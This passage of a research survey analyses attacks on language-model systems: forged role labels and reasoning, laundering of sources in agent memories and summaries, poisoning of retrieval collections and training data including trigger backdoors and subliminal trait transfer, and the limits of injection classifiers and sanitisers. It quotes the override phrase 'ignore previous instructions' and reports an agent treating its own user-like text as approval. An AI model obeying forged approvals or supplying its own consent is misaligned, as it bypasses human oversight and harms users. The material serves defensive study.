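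Each test document contained a dummy password or access key. The system's instructions told the model not to reveal such values, while the user asked for an exact copy of the line containing one. DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed the value in 0.5% of cases without a forged label and in 28.0% with the most effective label. In a second experiment, this model's average disclosure rate was 20.5% with forged labels and 30.0% with planted commands. The two rates were about equal on Qwen3.5-397B, at 87.5% and 85.1%, and neither exceeded 1.5% on GPT-5.5.

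The label affected Qwen3.5-397B's behavior through what it claimed, not simply by looking like metadata. The model was already unsafe without a label, revealing the value in 68.0% of cases. A label permitting disclosure raised the rate to 91.5%, but a nonsense label left it at 69.0% and one forbidding quotation at 67.0%.

Zhu also moved the authority claim between sources while keeping its meaning fixed. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model revealed the value, out of 200 cases for each figure.

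| Where the claim of authority appeared | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro Low |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Text written by the system | 15.0 | 87.0 |
| Label written by the document's author | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Quotation inside the document | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Author's label, after a statement that such labels are only data | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Gemini acted on the claim only when it came from the system, as a model that distinguishes between sources should. DeepSeek responded even more strongly to the forged label in the document than to the real one. It seems to have treated the forged label as though the application had written it. Official-sounding words alone don't explain this, because DeepSeek ignored the same claim in a quotation.

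Gemini is not immune despite its zero, since a forged official note made it reveal the value in 14.0% of cases in another experiment. Two runs of a test with retrieved documents, apparently with the same setup, gave 0.0% and 29.0% for the same label. One result per model is not enough to establish whether that model can recognise a forged label.

### How a model infers a role from style

Forged records and labels work when a model attributes text to the wrong source. Ye and colleagues call this error role confusion. They trace it to the effect they saw in the gardening conversation, where the style of the text influenced the model more than the role markers did.

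Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four models with 200 real conversations. With the correct markers, their classifier gave users' messages an average probability of 84–99.7% of being user text. When they wrapped the same messages in tool markers, the probability was still 76–88%. An ordinary instruction injection likewise places text that reads like a user's message inside tool markers.

Forged reasoning exploits the same weakness, and a model that mistakes the forgery for its own conclusion has little reason to check it again. Plain harmful requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time on the six models tested. Forged reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini and two open models from OpenAI, and 17–52% of the time on the GPT-5 family.

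Forged reasoning also made planted commands more effective. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command worked in 0–2% of attempts on most models and 26% on one. With forged reasoning added, it worked in 56–70%.

The classifier's scores predicted which attacks would succeed. On average, it scored forged passages at 79% as reasoning, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for forged passages with the characteristic style removed. Of all 626 attempts, those in the lowest-scoring group succeeded 9% of the time and those in the highest-scoring group 90%. Ye and colleagues also tested commands in web pages, putting 212 different framings around the same command. Framings that simply stated that the command came from the user tended to get the highest scores for user text. The success rate rose from 2%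 in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest.

These experiments establish that style affects success, but they are weaker evidence that the model complies because of the role it assigns to the text. A phrase could raise both the classifier's score and the chance of compliance without one causing the other. The classifier is also only a moderately good detector. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports that similar classifiers had AUROC scores from 0.63 to 0.82 in an exploratory test on a Qwen and a Gemma model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

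Ye and colleagues later reported that the newest closed models mostly resist forged reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to distrust reasoning that sounds unlike their own, but still can't identify roles reliably. They also point out that role confusion can happen without an attacker. Claude has sometimes written text that sounded like a user's command and later treated it as one. An agent that does this could supply its own approval for an action that needs a person's consent.

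### Reading a role and acting on it

Researchers have to change a model's representation of a role to find out whether it affects the model's actions. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in small open models, mainly Qwen2.5 7B.

They first checked that a command's role can be identified from a model's activations, independently of surface form. They wrote prompts in which the same command was either a request to carry out or part of a note to summarise, with and without quotation marks. In the hardest test, quotation marks appeared with one role in the training data and with the other in the test data. Classifiers using the models' activations still reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen and 0.918 on Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier given only features such as length, punctuation and position scored 0.508, close to chance.

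They then took pairs of user requests, one calling for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. While the model processed one request, they replaced part of its activations with the corresponding part from the other:

h′ = h + d dᵀ(h₀ − h)

Here h is the model's activation, h₀ is the activation from the other request, and d is a unit vector in the direction that separates instructions from data. The formula changes only the activation's component along d. The comparison test kept that component and replaced everything else. The table gives the percentage of 100 tool choices that changed.

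| Layer | Only the role component replaced | Everything else replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 82 | 4 |
| 20 | 96 | 6 |
| 22 | 98 | 7 |

Role was readable at earlier layers than those where these edits had much effect. In a separate set of recorded attacks, the role direction already distinguished successful attacks from failed ones at layer 12 (AUROC 0.817). Harmfulness and refusal showed a similar separation in jailbreaks.

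The large effect at layers 18 to 22 is harder to interpret. Both requests in a pair are genuine user instructions, so they should hardly differ in role. If replacing the role component switches the tool from a calculator to a weather service, that component probably also carries information about the task. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tests how sensitive the model is to this direction, not the effect of role alone.

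Results on recorded attacks strengthen that doubt. In AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, editing Qwen's activations along the general role direction left attack success near its 34.6% baseline, as did editing along a random direction. Editing along a direction calculated from the difference between successful and failed Slack attacks reduced attack success to 21.2%, but such a direction can capture any difference between the two groups, including ones unrelated to role.

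The edit's effect also depended on where it was applied and which channel the attack used. In another set of attacks, applying a direction of this kind just before the agent acted cut the attack success rate from 84.4% to 31.3%. Applying it to the injected text cut the rate to 28.1%, but applying it at a random position only lowered it to 83.3%. A direction learned from tool outputs reduced the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but barely affected attacks through Slack messages or stored memory. On Llama, a fixed direction did not help against attacks adapted to the defense, and their success rate went from 26.3% to 27.4%.

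Role confusion may still explain many injections, especially in the models that Ye and colleagues tested. But the signal a classifier uses to identify a text's role may not be the part of the computation that determines what the model does with the text.

### Origins lost in summaries and memories

A system can also lose a text's origin by itself. If the factory's assistant saves a note that Aldmoor's certificate has lapsed but omits that the claim came from the forum, a later session cannot tell it from a fact in the supplier register, even if the earlier model identified the source correctly.

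*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* defines this loss as a gain in authority. It ranks sources from lowest to highest as unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. For a claim q in a stored memory, the rule is

authority(q) ≤ min {authority(o) : o is an observation that supports q}

A claim must not have more authority than its weakest supporting source, unless the system has recorded a specific event that raises it, such as the user confirming the claim. Laundering occurs when the memory presents a claim as having more authority than this rule allows. The forum post is an external source, so a note that the user avoids Aldmoor because of its certificate would break the rule by looking like user history.

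Giving a conclusion the minimum authority among its sources makes sense when it depends on all of them, because one false source would undermine it. The rule is too strict when several sources independently support the same claim. Applied literally, it would reduce a claim in the supplier register to the authority of a forum post that agreed with it, so an attacker could weaken a true record by repeating it on the forum.

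*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* used six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to write the memories. In scenarios based on AgentDojo, 95.8–100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something similar. The prompt asked for helpful memories and did not tell the models to track sources, so these figures apply to models that haven't been asked for provenance.

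In another set of scenarios, memories written by Qwen2.5 14B led to an unauthorised action in 93.3% of cases. A content filter reduced this to 20.0%, but for attacks with more indirect wording, the rate stayed at 93.3% even with the filter. The rewriting that removes the source can also remove the suspicious wording, so the memory may contain nothing that looks like an injection.

Summaries of long coding sessions are less likely to lose track of where text came from. The *Compaction Laundering* study used the real summary prompts of nine coding agents and planted a false approval in a tool's output. Five of the agents first convert the conversation to plain text, with a label before each message naming its sender. An attacker can forge a user message by imitating these labels. The summaries from these five agents attributed the forged approval to the user in 87–100% of runs, depending on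 the agent. The other four agents store each message's role in a separate field, and the same attack failed in all 60 runs.

The forged label accounted for most of the effect. On pi, one of the five agents, 87% of summaries attributed the approval to the user with the label, and 6% did without it. With three versions of another agent's summary prompt, the figures without a label were 0%, 3% and 28%. The summarising models came from leading laboratories and were probably much more capable than the memory writers. This may partly explain why they distinguished sources so much better, though the difference in prompts may also matter.

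The four resistant agents also complicate the account by Ye and colleagues. The markers that made little difference in the gardening conversation were enough here for models to attribute the forged line correctly. Newer models may use the markers better. Summarizing also requires the model to state who said what, which is a different task from representing each word's role while reading.

Once a summary attributes a false statement to the user, agents treat it much like something the user said. In one test, the summary contained an instruction to leave a certain file alone, although the agent's task required editing that file. The agent's plan avoided the file in 98% of runs when the user had given the instruction, 92% when it came from a tool's output and 6% when nobody had given it. The false statement persisted when the context was summarised again, and the share of summaries on pi that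 attributed it to the user stayed at 67% over five successive rounds.

A forged approval to run the attacker's program also worked as well as a real one. With either, agents ran the program in five out of five trials when sessions were about 26,000 tokens long, but in two out of five when they were about 263,000 tokens long, perhaps because the approval was less prominent in a longer summary. These trials gave a finished summary to a fresh agent. When the whole attack ran in the pi product, it succeeded about half the time. The agent had often inspected the attacker's page and raised doubts about it before the summary was written, and the forged approval was less likely to work when the summary preserved those doubts.

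## Laundered content in training data and reference collections

An agent that saves an unsourced note creates its own false record, whereas in poisoning an attacker plants one. Poisoned text retrieved from a searched collection is in the model's context when it answers, so anyone who logs the retrieved documents can read it. Poisoned training data changes the model's weights, so the model can later give the attacker's answer even when the user's question and everything else in the context are ordinary.

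The factory's assistant might act on a planted report about Aldmoor's certificate that it finds in a library of supplier news, or its developer might have trained it on data that favours Corvane. Relying only on the supplier register would block the report but would not remove a learned preference for Corvane, which could affect any decision the register doesn't cover.

### Getting found and getting believed

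Systems that answer from a collection usually work by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system turns the question and every document into lists of numbers, scores each document by how closely its list matches the question's, and gives the model the few documents with the highest scores, often five. A planted document has to get through both the search and the model:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(accepted, given retrieval)

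PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack by Zou and colleagues, plants text with two parts. One part resembles the question, so that the search finds the text, and the other states the wrong answer. The attack usually plants several documents for each question, and these can make up much of what the model reads. Newer attacks plant only one, because an attacker may get only one chance to add something.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five attacks under this limit, using 100 questions from each of three benchmarks: Natural Questions, HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from several pages) and MS MARCO (web searches). The table gives attack success rates in percent on Llama 3 8B.

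| Attack | What the planted document contains | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | The question and a claim | 32 | 27 | 37 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | A template that calls the old answer outdated and the new one current | 47 | 43 | 28 |
| CorruptRAG-AK | The same message, reworded by a model | 73 | 63 | 58 |
| AuthChain | A chain of evidence and an authority | 83 | 69 | 53 |
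| ToxicRAG | Invented events that overturn the old answer, and many authorities that agree on the new one | 88 | 80 | 62 |

A high position in the search results did not guarantee success. On Natural Questions, a planted document came first for 90% of questions with PoisonedRAG and for 47% with ToxicRAG. (These figures count any planted document, including those written for other questions.)

Both versions of CorruptRAG make the same claim, so the difference in their success rates is a rough measure of the effect of content laundering. Rewording the template raised success by 20 to 30 percentage points without adding a reason to believe the claim. Some of that gain may come from a check, used only in the reworded version, that a model gives the wrong answer after reading the text.

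ToxicRAG adds two kinds of rationale. Its document starts from the accepted answer, for example that Greg Wise played Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*. It then tells a story about newly found contracts that correct the credit, and lists film institutions that now name Hugh Grant. Lu and colleagues found that varying the number of institutions from 5 to 25 made little difference, but they didn't test the story without the institutions or the institutions without the story, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

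ToxicRAG's lead over the other attacks is also uncertain. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 0 to 11 points, depending on the benchmark and model. But in a later comparison of search methods, with apparently the same settings, its success rate on Natural Questions was 71% instead of 88%. The collections were also tiny. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues searched 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, although the full benchmark has 2.7 million. The results are therefore much better evidence of how planted passages affect models' answers than of whether a real search would retrieve those passages.

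### Conceding the right answer

In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the full collections and tested the parts of a similar attack separately. Their planted document also presents the correct answer as an earlier one and then reports a correction to the record. In one example, the model was asked how many episodes a season of the television series *Chicago Fire* had. The document stated that the studio first listed 23 and that later production records confirmed 24. The model answered 24 and cited those records. The document dated the first listing to January 2013, more than two years before the season aired, but the model's response did not point out the discrepancy.

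To find out which part matters, Zhao and colleagues wrote six versions of the document for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions. The table gives attack success rates in percent on Llama 3.1 8B.

| How the document treats the correct answer | Without a story | With an invented correction to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 55 | 60 |
| Denies it | 64 | 73 |
| Accepts it as the earlier answer | 65 | 82 |

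The search returned the planted document for 94–100% of questions in every version. It returned the bare assertion most often, but that version had the lowest success rate, so the differences in success come from how often the model accepted the document after retrieval. For the full attack, the search returned the document 97% of the time and the model accepted it in 84.5% of those cases, giving an overall success rate of 82%.

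The story added 5 points when the document left out the correct answer and 17 when the document acknowledged it. A false reason seems to work best when it explains why the model has seen a different answer elsewhere. If the document leaves out the correct answer, the model may still find that answer in a genuine passage or remember it from training, and nothing in the document explains the conflict.

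Zhao and colleagues argue that conceding the correct answer works better than denying it, but their evidence for this is weaker. The two did equally well without a story. Conceding did 9 points better when a story was included, though a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. They also had the attacker ask the target system beforehand which sources it trusts. This raised success by 9 points on Natural Questions and 5 on HotpotQA and lowered it by 1 on MS MARCO, but none of these differences is clear.

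The attack succeeded 82% of the time on both Natural Questions and HotpotQA, compared with 49% and 56% for planted commands. On MS MARCO it succeeded only 40% of the time, compared with 48% for the commands and 60% for CorruptRAG-AK. Zhao and colleagues suspect that MS MARCO's keyword-heavy questions favour attacks that repeat the keywords. But the search returned their document for 99% of these questions, so a failure to match keywords cannot explain the poor result. Without an attack, the model answered 87 of the MS MARCO questions correctly, compared with 66 for Natural Questions, so the genuine evidence may have been harder to override.

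Inspecting only the wording of these documents would reveal little, because real corrections take the same form. Even after every retrieved passage was rewritten, the attack still succeeded 63% of the time on Natural Questions. ASTUTE, which compares the retrieved passages with each other and with the model's own knowledge, reduced the success rate to 30%. Another method, which reads each passage separately and then combines the answers, reduced it to 43%. Like the corroboration rule for travel reviews, both methods could also suppress a true correction from a single source. Vetting the source avoids that problem if the system can establish that a studio record came from the studio.

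### Split documents and reworded questions

These experiments assume that the planted document enters the collection whole and that users type exactly the question the attacker prepared for. But many systems split documents into chunks before indexing them, and people word their questions differently. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that both chunking and rewording weaken earlier attacks. On questions about Harry Potter, with chunks of 128 tokens and Llama 3 8B, the most successful earlier attack, AuthChain, had a success rate of 54%. Rewording the questions cut the success of the earlier attacks by a further 40–50%.

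A long rationale is especially likely to be split into chunks. ToxicRAG's documents can run to 220 words, or roughly 300 tokens, so a system with 128-token chunks would cut one that long into three. The first chunk might contain only the correct answer and help the model. The documents by Zhao and colleagues average 40 words and would often stay whole, but neither team tested split documents or reworded questions.

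Confundo trains a small language model to write text that works under these conditions. Training rewards the model when a search finds its text and when a substitute model gives the wrong answer after reading it. The text must also read fluently and work even when the question is reworded or the text is randomly cut. The generated texts averaged 31 words and succeeded 88% of the time, and rewording the questions lowered this by only 7%.

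Hu and colleagues then removed parts of the training one at a time. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Planted text retrieved | Success on Qwen3 8B | Success on Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | 88 | 88 |
| No reward for being found | 66 | 53 | 61 |
| No reward for changing the answer | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| No reward for fluency | 93 | 77 | 72 |
| No training for splitting and rewording | 91 | 62 | 59 |

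Training for splitting and rewording mattered mostly after retrieval. Without it, the search still found the text 91% of the time, but success fell by 26 to 29 points. Removing the reward for changing the answer should mainly affect acceptance, yet the search then found almost none of the texts. The paper doesn't explain why, so we can't tell from this result how much the reward contributes to acceptance.

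Confundo's texts seem to work without a rationale. The published example states the wrong answer three times in slightly different words. The question is which team has the ball at one point in a fictional match, so the model probably has no firm prior answer that conflicts with the text. That may be why repetition was enough here, while the bare assertions in the study by Zhao and colleagues succeeded only 55% of the time.

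A filter for odd-sounding text would miss most of these documents, because they are more predictable to a language model than the genuine ones. A person might still notice the repetition if the text were visible, but Hu and colleagues suggest that website owners could hide it in a page's code to spoil the answers of anyone who copies the page without permission. On a test page about an invented academic, a RAG system could answer 40 questions before they added the hidden text and 2 afterwards. Comparing the code with what visitors see would help in that case, but vetting the author would not, since the false text comes from the page's rightful owner.

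### A few visible documents in training data

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 such documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents were enough even for the largest model, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They averaged 1,680 tokens each and made up 0.00016% of its training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, which made poisoning large models look impractical.

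When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. In a separate experiment on a model that switched from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

People or simple filters could have caught the gibberish, because it is conspicuous. The trigger also has to appear when someone uses the model, which leaves a trace of the attack. The difficulty for a developer is that the filter has to find 250 documents in a very large collection. The study does not establish that 250 documents would also be enough to plant a subtle falsehood that the rest of the data contradicts.

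Medical misinformation is closer to that case, as it reads like other medical text and needs no trigger. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues replaced or added text amounting to 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

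Alber and colleagues then checked the model's answers against a structured database of biomedical facts. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, though about a fifth of those it flagged were harmless. Content inspection can work here because medicine has a large body of settled facts to compare the answers with. The same method could in principle screen the training data, but it needs a trusted reference for whatever the attacker lies about.

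### Reasoning on one subject, answers on another

Developers also train models on examples of worked reasoning, each with a question, a long chain of steps and a final answer. Many developers download these examples from public sites. In *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026), the attacker alters only the steps. The final answer remains correct, so a developer who checks the answers finds no errors.

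Chaudhari and colleagues altered 10 of 1,000 examples, all on organic chemistry, and trained Qwen2.5 14B on the full set. They then asked the model 100 questions that were not in the training data. The original model never showed the behaviour the attacker wanted.

| Subject of the questions | What the attacker wants | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Organic chemistry | Recommend an invented textbook | 79% |
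| Organic chemistry | Treat aromaticity as a property of benzene-like molecules only | 43% |
| Online privacy | Recommend NordVPN, a privacy service | 69% |
| Online privacy | Overstate the anonymity that such services provide | 22% |

To make the altered chemistry examples, Chaudhari and colleagues first had a model write reasoning about privacy that recommended NordVPN, then had a model work that reasoning into the chemistry text. One such text could compare protecting a chemical reaction with protecting research data on a public network. The training data contains no questions about privacy, but it contains the recommendation and a reason for it, which helps explain why the trained model recommends NordVPN when a user asks about privacy. In the textbook experiment, the model never recommended the book in answers on other subjects.

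In a larger experiment, the researchers altered 200 of 20,000 programming examples so that the model would import a wrongly named software library when asked to write a web scraper. The model did so 98% of the time. An attacker who registered a malicious library under that name could then attack anyone who ran the generated code.

The poisoned chemistry data also made the model better at reasoning, raising its score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 78.0% to 88.2%. The lower score is from before any reasoning training, so the improvement presumably comes from the good reasoning in the data and not from the poison, but it still gives a developer a reason to keep the dataset. Training on more clean examples barely changed the attack's success rate, which went from 81% to 80%.

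Two general filters did poorly. A perplexity filter removes text that a language model finds hard to predict. To catch 15% of the altered examples, it had to discard 18% of the clean ones, which is worse than discarding at random. The other filter had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each chain of reasoning for consistency. When Chaudhari and colleagues joined the two pieces of reasoning with a bridging sentence, this filter caught 41% of the altered examples and wrongly flagged 14% of the clean ones. At the same false alarm rate, it caught only 18% of the altered examples in which a model had merged the two pieces smoothly. In a set of 1,000 examples with 10 altered this way, the filter would discard about 139 clean examples and leave 8 altered ones.

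Someone who knew what to look for could have done better than the filters, which had to look for any irregularity in reasoning that is naturally full of detours. A text search would easily find ten chemistry solutions that mention the same privacy service, and a reviewer might well wonder why they mention it. The invented textbook is harder to catch because a chemistry solution might plausibly cite a textbook. A developer would need to check that the book exists or know who had edited the data.

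### Poisoned reasoning that the answer ignores

In an earlier study, *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found it much harder to change a model's answers by altering the reasoning in its training examples. They also left the questions and answers correct. Their altered steps claimed that one problem was equivalent to another and then solved the other problem. Separate examples linked problem A to B, B to C and C to D, so no single example contained the whole route from A to D. Four of the researchers later worked on Thought-Transfer.

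With the largest number of altered examples, 64% of the model's chains of reasoning on these problems ended on the wrong problem, but only 14% of its answers did. Adding a special marker to the altered examples' answers raised the answer figure to 19%. Chains that crossed two links were rare, and those that crossed three were rarer still, so splitting the poison across examples added little.

Foerster and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that models notice inconsistencies and correct themselves. This happens, but they found the model openly debating the false link in only 17 of 680 chains. Much more often, the model's reasoning ended on the wrong problem, but it then gave the right answer without mentioning the change. The second explanation is that the written reasoning is disconnected from the answer. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that the training itself may have encouraged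 this, because every altered example paired wrong reasoning with a correct answer to the original question. A model trained on such examples can learn to ignore the reasoning.

This also helps reconcile the two studies. The attack by Foerster and colleagues had to replace a correct answer with an answer to another question, on the same problems for which the training data supplied correct answers. A recommendation for a textbook or a privacy service contradicts nothing in the training data and can appear alongside otherwise good advice. Thought-Transfer's results fit this account, since its success dropped by 36 and 47 points when the attacker wanted a false belief instead of a recommendation. The share of altered data does not by itself explain the difference, because altered examples made up as much as 17% of the data in Foerster and colleagues' study and only 1% in Thought-Transfer.

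Longer reasoning did not reliably remove the error either. When Chaudhari and colleagues increased their model's reasoning length, the error about aromaticity at first became less common, then returned at the longest settings. The recommendation rate stayed at about 80% throughout.

Content inspection had mixed results on the earlier attack too. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 64% of the altered examples in one set of problems, but also 44% of the clean ones. A mathematically competent checker should be able to reject a claim that factorials are the same as products of Fibonacci numbers. It is harder to separate that claim from the many honest mistakes that developers want to keep in reasoning data.

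### Traits without any visible content

In all of these cases the attacker's message is somewhere in the data, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that doesn't mention it, an effect they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a typical setup. A "teacher" model gets a system prompt telling it that it loves cats, then continues sequences of numbers. The researchers remove any output that refers to the trait and train a "student", a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked questions such as what its favourite animal is, the student often answers cats.

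According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), filtering in the original experiments removed 23–38% of the number sequences, but the trait still transferred. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that backdoors, as well as preferences, can transfer this way. It also describes a proposed mechanism in which a system prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and the student learns a similar vector by training on the teacher's output. If this mechanism is correct, the trait lies in small statistical differences spread over the whole dataset, and no individual example is suspicious.

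*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, which an attacker may be unable to arrange. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The effect also appears reliably in OpenAI's models, but the company does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so those results cannot show whether the effect depends on LoRA.

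Numbers may also be an unusually poor carrier of traits. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites a 2026 experiment in which ordinary language carried a trait between models with different architectures, which number sequences had mostly failed to do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) developed this into a practical attack that works whichever model produces the data and whichever model trains on it. The attack survived all 11 data filters and transformations they tried, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Even defenders who knew exactly how the attacker had placed the poison could not filter it out. The attack can also plant behaviour that appears only after a password.

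Inspecting the text is nearly useless against such an attack, because no sentence in the data has to be false or out of place. Draganov and colleagues recommend examining the model's internals and auditing its behaviour after training. To vet the source, a developer would need to know which model generated the data and what instructions it had, but a developer who downloads a public dataset usually has to trust the uploader about both.

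## Defenses that judge the text

Subliminal learning leaves no detectable message in the text, but most other attacks do. A defense can check whether that message looks like a command, whether it is harmful and whether it is true. These checks catch different attacks. In the valve example, a check for commands could stop the order to choose Corvane, but only a check for truth could stop the lie about Aldmoor's certificate. Stopping a jailbreak requires a check for harm.

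### Detecting commands

The crudest detectors use only grammar. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a program that marks a verb as an imperative if it heads a sentence and has no subject, and treats any text with more than one imperative as an injection. One of the paper's example sentences calls on the reader to stop illegal immigration and start protecting citizens. This is an ordinary political opinion, but the rule would apparently flag it as an attack because it contains two imperatives.

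Most injection classifiers learn from examples. A developer trains a small language model on texts labelled as attacks or harmless, and the application blocks any new text that the model scores above a threshold. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) built a dataset of 5,441 prompts in which neither position nor wording gives attacks away, as they often do in this task. Attacks and harmless instructions both appear inside and outside quoted documents, and harmless prompts also use words such as "ignore", for instance in a question about ignoring whitespace in code. Akhi kept three kinds of attack out of the training data: encoded commands, commands split into parts and commands in other languages.

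The classifier was right every time on a random tenth of the training pool, but 70.1% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. On the test set with the new kinds of attack, its accuracy was 75.5%, while labelling everything an attack would have scored 66.0%. It caught every command planted in a document but only 18.2% of the encoded attacks. Adding 24 examples of encoded and split commands to the training data raised its score on part of the test set from 66.7% to 96.5%, so a developer who finds a gap can close it with little new data. A filter could also decode any encoded text first, as Damianakis and Psounis have their annotators do before classifying an injection.

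Published classifiers have other weaknesses. One from ProtectAI caught all 300 encoded attacks in Akhi's test but only 78.9% of the commands planted in documents. One from deepset caught every attack but flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts.

Some of these classifiers seem to respond more to harmful wording than to commands. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested ProtectAI's classifier and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on commands planted in emails and tables. All three tended to miss commands that only changed the form of the model's output, such as commands to translate or encode it. In further tests, harmful wording affected the scores, while placing a command inside a document instead of presenting it alone did not raise them and sometimes lowered them. When a model rewrote the commands as innocuous prose, the classifiers missed nearly all of them, and some of the rewritten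 commands still worked. Content laundering can therefore defeat these classifiers even when the laundered text is still a command.

The classifiers were also confident about the attacks they missed, giving them an average probability of about 1% or less of being attacks. An application therefore cannot find these misses by sending borderline cases to a person.

Developers can train on more varied attacks, but these usually vary in how they phrase a command. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) uses a model to rewrite injections in different styles while keeping the instructed action the same. This might help a classifier catch the purchasing notice for Corvane, but it provides no examples of false claims. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) compares detecting a well-developed injection to detecting a lie, often without the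 necessary context. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that classifiers performed near chance on pairs of emails that differ in one clause.

### Commands found on the web

Classifiers could still be useful if most real attacks were crude. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for about 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387.

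Many of the injections were near copies, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. About 87% were invisible to a person viewing the page. Most of these were in places that browsers don't display, such as comments in the page's code and the headers a server sends with it. The rest used tricks such as tiny text or text the same colour as the background.

Over half of the injections (8,894) were meant to disrupt the model, for instance by making it produce random numbers. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 to expose bots, often with a request that any AI include a particular word in its reply. Only 1,521 were meant to promote a product, person or source, which is what the attacker wants in the valve example, and 13 to extract secrets. Some had more than one purpose.

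Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections told the model to abandon its task. But they found the injections by searching for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so the figure partly reflects their method. A false review contains no such phrase, and they acknowledge that the search may miss implicit manipulation. The survey therefore cannot show whether commands are more common on the web than false claims.

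The planted commands rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise 100 of the pages in four formats. The models obeyed the planted text in 3.9% of runs with plain text and in at most 1.1% with any of the other three formats, which preserve clues that the text was hidden. Longer formats also caused more errors, so some attacks failed only because the model produced no usable summary. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still obeyed it.

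### Rewriting commands

A sanitiser removes suspicious parts of a text so that the agent can use the rest. Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense*. It processes whatever the agent fetches before the agent reads it:

1. The software adds a harmless command about cleaning windows to the text.
2. A model replaces every command with a placeholder.
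3. If the added command is still there, the planted text may have interfered with the rewriting, so the software stops the agent.
4. Otherwise, a model looks for remaining commands, and the software stops the agent if it finds any.
5. The software deletes the placeholders and passes the remaining text to the agent.

None of the standard AgentDojo attacks succeeded against this sanitiser, while one of them succeeded 26.0% of the time against an earlier version of Prompt Guard. But when there was no attack, an agent running GPT-4o completed only 55.7% of its tasks with the sanitiser, compared with 79.4% with that version of Prompt Guard. Honest documents contain instructions too. If a bill asks for payment and the sanitiser rewrites the request as a statement that payment is possible, some models fail to make a payment the user wanted.

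Walter and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, in which a model with full knowledge of the defense kept revising the planted text for each case. It succeeded 15% of the time against this defense, 49% against the next best, and 75% with no defense. Many of the successful texts were not phrased as commands. Some described a series of tool calls as part of a benchmark, some imitated a system's policy notice, and others reported a fault that made an extra step seem necessary. In one case, the attacking model gave the agent a reason to visit another address by writing that a page's content had temporarily moved there.

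In all these tests, the attacker wanted the agent to call a particular tool, so the 15% figure does not cover false claims that only affect a decision, such as which supplier to choose. A statement that Aldmoor's certificate has lapsed contains nothing the sanitiser is meant to change, and Walter and colleagues expect data-only attacks to get past it.

### Judging the request and the answer together

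A defense can catch a jailbreak in the answer even if the request looks innocent. In 2025, Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, which check both. One classifier read the request for signs of harm, and another read only the answer. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules, the "constitution", about what a chat assistant may help with.

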